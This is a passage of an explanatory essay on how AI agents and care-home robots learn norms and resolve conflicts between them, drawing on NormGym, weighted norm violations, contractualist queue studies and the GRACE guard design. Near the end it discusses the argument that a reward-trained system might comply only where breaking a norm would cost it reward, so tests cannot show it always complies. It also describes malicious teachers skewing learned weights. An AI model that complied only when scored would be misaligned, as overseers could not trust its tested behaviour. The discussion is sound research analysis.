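The models' statements of the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that it must not go within six squares of anyone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves during that time without a sanction, but the model revised its belief only when it received a sanction itself.

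The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. The measure is imperfect, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself scored how well each statement matched the true norm, and people who checked a sample agreed with only about 70% of its scores.

A robot that learns norms by breaking them would be a poor fit for a care home, because it would have to break serious ones. Most people in the experiment said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

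Training did little to fix the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined choosing permitted moves with judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It raised joint success from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. The model's accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4% to 83.6% on norms it hadn't trained on, so it had improved at judging moves but made little use of that skill when it had to discover a norm for itself. Its judgments still barely changed after it watched other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

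### How the models compare with people

The 88% for people is based on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The figure shows that people could solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check. But suppose, for simplicity, that each attempt either succeeds or fails, and that a person has a 41% chance of success. At least one of four people would then succeed on about 88% of the norms (1 − 0.59⁴). The average person may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5, which tried each norm once.

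### From a new layout to a new social setting

A new layout is also a much smaller change than a new social setting. The library in NormGym has different walls, doors and counters from the café, but the agents make the same moves and the same norm is in force. The model's instructions state that there is a norm to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can change, that feedback is often unclear, and that people behave less uniformly than the programs in NormGym.

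When the residents move to the dining room, nobody marks the robot with a red X, and the robot would have to find out which of the lounge's norms still apply. A test closer to this situation would move the newcomer to a community that kept only some of the old norms, and measure how soon it stopped following the rest.

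## What a robot should do when norms conflict or are contested

At two in the morning, the robot hears a thud behind Ruth's closed bedroom door. Nobody may enter a resident's bedroom uninvited, but anyone who notices an emergency has to help. The robot knows both norms but still has to choose between them. Malle and colleagues' graded scale would rank the duty to help as stronger, but that ranking doesn't settle what the robot should do when the thud may have been a dropped book.

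### Putting a cost on each violation

In standard deontic logic, if a robot must enter a room and must also stay out, then every action is obligatory, even an unrelated one such as painting the ceiling. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) avoids this problem by letting the robot temporarily suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty.

They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G ("always") and U ("until"). The care home's rule about washing hands becomes

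¬serve U washed

which means that the robot doesn't serve food until it has washed. Each norm also has a weight, w, for its importance. At every time step, t, the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and the total cost of a plan is

Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The number γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count a little less. The robot can't be sure how events will turn out, so it looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

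Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot's norms had weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to people while they are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for preventing injury to people.

| Situation | Cost of the main options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps making messes and the battery is limited | Brief lapses in cleaning cost less than a permanent one | Cleans for as long as it can, then recharges |
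| A puddle would damage the robot but will soon evaporate | Wait: 2.97. Vacuum: 200 | Waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass could injure the person, and the robot can't warn them | Leave it for one step: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums up the glass and damages itself |
| The same, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Interrupts the call |

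These are sensible choices, but the last one depends on γ, which was 0.99. Of the 103.96, 100, or 1 / (1 − 0.99), comes from leaving the floor dirty forever. If γ were 0.995, that part would be 200 and the total about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz included γ to keep the sums finite, and they say it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

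The method also scales badly. With four norms, there are 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step, and with twenty there are over a million. The robot must also know in advance how likely each action is to lead to each result, which no robot in a care home could know.

### The closed bedroom door

The same reasoning applies to a single decision. Suppose the penalty is 4 for entering Ruth's room uninvited and 10 for ignoring a real emergency. If the probability of an emergency is p, the expected penalty is 4 for entering and 10p for staying outside. The robot should therefore enter when p is greater than 0.4.

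Suppose the robot starts with p, the probability that Ruth is in trouble, at 0.05. A thud like this has a probability of 0.8 if she is in trouble and 0.1 if she isn't. Hearing it raises p to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30, which isn't enough for the robot to go in, so it knocks and calls her name. Silence has a probability of 0.9 if she is in trouble and 0.4 if she is merely asleep. If she doesn't answer, p rises to about 0.49 and the robot goes in.

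This calculation includes a penalty of 4 for entering even if Ruth is lying on the floor. But people might say that the norm has an exception for emergencies, so that entering violates nothing if the emergency is real. The expected penalty for entering would then be 4 × (1 − p), and the threshold would drop to 4/14, or about 0.29, so the robot should go in as soon as it hears the thud. A designer therefore has to decide whether an emergency outweighs the norm or is an exception to it.

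The best choice also depends on which options the robot has. Suppose it can call a nurse, with a penalty of 0.5 for the interruption plus 3 for the delay if the emergency is real. The total penalty is at most 3.5, so calling is always better than entering. It is also better than doing nothing once p exceeds 0.5/7, or about 0.07. A robot that can summon help quickly should rarely have to enter a bedroom uninvited.

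Some people object to trading privacy off against other values at all. A designer could instead use a strict ranking, in which no amount of privacy outweighs a risk to life. Kasenberg and Scheutz mention such rankings as an option for future work. Under a strict ranking, however, the robot would enter whenever it heard a creak, because even a tiny chance of an emergency would outrank Ruth's privacy.

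### Where the weights come from

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights for the vacuum cleaner themselves. Researchers could ask people instead, but as with Malle's scale, people's ratings may only rank the norms, without showing how much more one matters than another.

A robot might also learn the weights by watching what people do when norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, tested this on a grid of nine cells, with a program in place of a person. The program's goal was to reach a good cell in one corner, and a bad cell lay on the direct route. If avoiding the bad cell had less than 1.82 times the weight of being in the good one, the program went straight through the bad cell. At higher weights it took a detour through the centre, and at still higher weights a longer one around the far side. Above 14 times the weight, it no longer went to the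 good cell.

The learner copied the demonstrator's behaviour exactly in three of the four cases. In the fourth it found roughly the right balance but would have acted wrongly in some cells. The learner didn't recover the weights themselves. When the true weights were both 0.5, for example, it estimated 0.67 and 0.33, because any ratio below 1.82 produces the same route.

Demonstrations in the care home would have the same limit. If a carer enters when she thinks an emergency is 50% likely, but not when she thinks it is 30% likely, she shows only that she considers entering between 30% and 50% as bad as ignoring an emergency. A robot could narrow this range by posing new dilemmas to people, as Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, which would be quicker than waiting for similar situations to arise in the home.

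### What everyone could accept

Weights also leave out some considerations that people use. Suppose eight residents are queueing at the tea trolley and each takes a minute to serve. The last one walks to the front. She waits seven minutes less and the other seven each wait one minute more, so the total waiting time is unchanged. The residents would think this was wrong, but a robot that only added up the minutes would not detect a problem.

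Contractualism, a family of theories in moral philosophy, judges actions by what the people affected could agree to. One way to apply it is to ask what would happen if everyone felt at liberty to do the same. If all eight residents crowded around the trolley and each took a minute and a half to serve, their combined wait would rise from 28 minutes to 42. Without the words "felt at liberty", the test would condemn becoming a dentist, since things would go badly if everyone became one.

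Queues make a good test case because the rule is simple but has many exceptions. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) points out that a deli customer can probably get a new spoon without queueing again, but can't go to the front to order a soda, even if that takes no longer than asking for tap water. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study by Awad and colleagues in which 403 people judged such cases in a deli, a classroom, an airport and a queue for a bathroom. The cases differed in how long the person skipping the queue would delay everyone else, how badly off that person would be if they had to wait, and whether they had already waited once. One case involved a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar.

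Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022), in *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, used situations that people couldn't have met before. Their 58 participants watched clips of a video game in which eight characters queue for water. Some clips had a single well, so the queue kept access fair, while others had enough room at the water for everybody, so nobody needed to queue. When one character left the queue and went straight to the water, participants accepted this in 89.1% of trials where the queue served no purpose, but in only 28% of trials where it served one. The delay the character caused couldn't fully explain the difference. No participant thought leaving the queue was always wrong.

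A later experiment measured how much the "what if everyone" question helps predict moral judgments. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) simulated what would happen on 39 maps if all eight characters headed straight for the water. They combined the result with measures of what actually happened, such as total time saved and how many characters lost their place. The combination correlated 0.89 with the average moral judgments of 49 people, compared with 0.84 without the simulation.

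Actual outcomes predicted most of the judgments, and the hypothetical question made a modest difference overall. The question mattered most when it supported a different judgment from the outcomes. On one map, a character slightly improved the total by jumping the queue and did very little harm, but participants still judged this wrong. The question seems to matter more to some people than to others, since it helped predict the judgments of 64% of participants. Nearly all the participants in this experiment grew up in the United States, so a robot's designers shouldn't assume that other communities judge queues the same way.

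The question "What if everyone did that?" is less hypothetical for a robot than for a person, because every copy of the robot may follow the same policy. If one robot skips knocking whenever it expects a resident to be asleep, so will the others. But a robot would need a way to answer the question without too much computation. *How do People Universalize?* notes that fully representing a world without the rule is extremely complex, since everyone in it plans around everyone else, and compares simpler methods that people might use.

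The answer also depends on how the robot describes the action. If everyone felt free to jump the queue, the queue would stop working, but if everyone felt free to jump it when their blood sugar was dangerously low, little would change. A robot that chose its own descriptions could justify almost anything by making them narrow enough.

### Reasons with an order of priority

A third approach gives the robot reasons instead of weights. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with three parts. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which can be almost any AI system, chooses the most useful action among them. A guard then checks that action and blocks it if it isn't permissible.

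The moral module contains rules that link a fact to a type of action, along with an order of priority for some pairs of rules. A person or committee called the Moral Advisor corrects it case by case, stating what the system did wrong, what it should have done, and why.

The main example is an AI therapist, which Jahn and colleagues use as an illustration but don't endorse. It starts with two rules, to protect private data and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient tells it where he is going and that he intends to harm himself. The first rule stops it from sharing his location, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the moral module adds a rule to report such risks, which takes priority over data protection.

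Then a patient in the same situation asks the robot not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about patients' wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The moral module therefore permits both actions and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which can estimate how serious the risk is. If the robot decides to report the risk but dials a number that isn't an emergency service, the guard can block the call.

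At Ruth's door, this robot could explain that it went in because it foresaw an emergency, and that this reason takes priority over her privacy. Staff could dispute and change that reason more easily than a weight of 4. But somebody still has to decide whether a 30% chance makes an emergency "foreseeable". The design also helps least in the hardest cases, because when the rules don't settle what to do, the part of the system built to pursue its task makes the moral choice. A safer version might ask the advisor first whenever there is time. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, but not yet a full evaluation.

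### Whom the robot should learn from

All of these methods rely on somebody to supply the weights, judgments or corrections. The learner in Kasenberg and Scheutz's grid treats whatever the demonstrator does as permissible, so a robot that learns this way from a careless carer will learn that carelessness is acceptable. Jahn and colleagues instead give the final say to the Moral Advisor, which could be a user, an expert committee or a set of publicly agreed principles. This protects the robot from a mischievous visitor but not from a bad advisor.

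A robot that learns from everybody needs protection against people who mislead it. Suppose ten people are asked what the robot's penalty should be for entering a bedroom uninvited. Nine say 4, and one, who wants the robot out of the building, says 100. The average is 13.6, which is more than the penalty of 10 for ignoring an emergency, so the robot would leave Ruth on the floor even if it were certain that she had fallen. The median is still 4. Using the median limits what a few malicious teachers can do, but the robot would also ignore a resident who has good reason to fear someone coming into her room at night.

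A better solution for bedrooms is to ask the person whose room it is. Ruth might tell the robot to come in whenever it hears a fall, while her neighbour might want it to fetch a nurse. Their answers needn't affect each other. Rules for the lounge are different, because they affect everyone there. Staff know more than residents about who may enter the medicine room. Who should teach the robot therefore depends on the norm, and particularly on who suffers when the robot gets it wrong.

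### Unjust norms and changing norms

The robot's teachers may be honest and agree with one another but still be wrong. Suppose the residents at one table refuse to let a newcomer sit with them because of his accent. A robot that learned its norms from what they enforce might show him to another table.

The weights would not reveal a problem, since the robot would only learn that seating him there carries a large penalty. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to models that represent values only as preferences. When a society moves from accepting slavery to rejecting it, such a model represents the change in preferences but not the fact that it was progress. They want models that also represent the reasons behind values and norms, such as contractualist models. A contractualist robot could at least check whether the newcomer has reason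 to accept the rule. Edelman and colleagues describe this kind of approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

In the meantime, a designer could separate obeying a norm from enforcing it. The robot can serve tea at that table without telling the newcomer to move, and it can report the matter to the manager. If the manager sides with the table, the robot needs some limits that nobody in the home can change, such as the law against discrimination. These limits do impose outside values on the community, but a robot that enforced whatever the majority demanded would also be taking sides.

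Norms also change for ordinary reasons, and the first sign is often that people stop following them. In Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine's experiment, participants accepted leaving a useful queue in 28% of trials when one character did it and in 72% when all eight did. A robot should therefore relax some norms as people abandon them, but not all, since participants still objected in more than a quarter of the trials when nobody was left in the queue.

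New instructions raise a similar question. If Ruth says "just come in" one evening, she may mean that evening or from now on. A simple rule of always following the latest instruction would let one casual remark erase a norm she has insisted on for years. Arnold and Scheutz suggest keeping part of the norm outside the robot. They draw on the philosophical idea of the extended mind, that things outside a person's head can be part of how that person thinks, and argue that cues in the surroundings can similarly support norms. For example, Ruth could hang a sign on her door when she doesn't want visitors. She could change the norm herself at any time, and staff would see the same sign as the robot.

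### Different norms for robots and for people

Copying people is also limited because people may not want a robot to behave as a person would. Malle and colleagues found evidence of this in 2015, when they had participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repair worker could save the four by diverting the train onto a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Some participants read that the worker was a human, and others that it was a robot. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person to save four, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

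A robot that had learned only from human behaviour would therefore have learned the wrong norm for itself, at least in this case. The experiment concerns a dilemma that almost nobody faces, so it doesn't show how large the difference is for everyday norms, but there could easily be one. Ruth might mind less if a robot, rather than a carer, saw her in her nightdress, or she might mind more because the robot has a camera. If her discomfort at a robot's entry were 2, the robot should go in when an emergency is more than 20% likely, and if it were 8, only above 80%. Watching carers wouldn't reveal either figure, so the designers would have to ask residents about the robot specifically, and ask again once they had lived with it.

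### Holding a norm or avoiding a penalty

Suppose the robot has learned from rewards to knock, and it knocks at every door. Two papers from 2026 argue that this kind of training doesn't give it a norm in the full sense. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that the training turns norms into prices. A system's trainers want it to learn "do not do X", but it learns that doing X lowers its reward. Training can only score the behaviour it covers, so a system that complies in every situation could earn the same scores as one that complies only where breaking the norm would lower its reward. On this argument, good test results can't establish that a system will always comply.

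Baum and colleagues accept that training may well produce some systems that always comply with norms, and they don't claim that trained systems secretly want to break norms. Some might object that designers now give models written rules to follow. They answer that a model also learns how to turn those rules into actions from scored behaviour, so the same doubt applies.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and argues that systems trained this way can't be governed by norms at all. The paper is mainly about language models trained on human ratings, a method that compresses politeness, accuracy, safety and everything else into a single score. According to Sarma, an agent governed by norms must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and be able to stop when it is about to cross one. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other breaks off because continuing is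 impermissible, whereas an autopilot keeps looking for the best solution.

This argument supports only a weaker conclusion. A reward shapes a model during training, but the finished model needn't calculate a reward each time it acts, and it may have learned to refuse some requests whatever the benefit. Sarma's first condition also fits only some norms. Perhaps nobody should weigh convenience against the rule that forbids taking a resident's medication, but a good carer does weigh privacy against safety when she hears a thud. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot stores its norms explicitly and weighs every one of them against the others, so explicit storage wouldn't satisfy Sarma either.

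Defenders of trained systems can reply that reliable conduct is enough. A resident who wants the robot to knock has little reason to care whether it does so out of respect for a norm or to avoid a penalty. Jahn and colleagues similarly treat their system as if it were a moral agent, without claiming that it is one. Sarma distinguishes being reliable from being governed by norms, and compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may convey the same fact accurately, but only the witness is obliged to tell the truth. For most of what happens in a care home, a robot that behaves reliably would be enough, even if it isn't governed by norms.

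The reply works only if the conduct is reliable, and on this point the argument about prices is stronger than the one about agency. A home can watch the robot knock a thousand times, but it can't watch the robot in every situation it will meet. Baum and colleagues conclude that designers should remove serious violations from the system's options instead of trying to make it internalise norms more deeply. Two of them helped design GRACE, whose guard is a mechanism of this kind, so they aren't neutral about the remedy. The remedy is still reasonable for the medicine room, since the home can choose not to give the robot a key.

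Withholding the key keeps the medicines safe, even though the robot isn't following a norm. The same solution would be dangerous at Ruth's door, because a robot that can't enter uninvited can't help her when she falls. It would also be hard to apply to the rule against discussing her illness, because the guard would first have to detect that a sentence is about her illness and that another resident can hear it.
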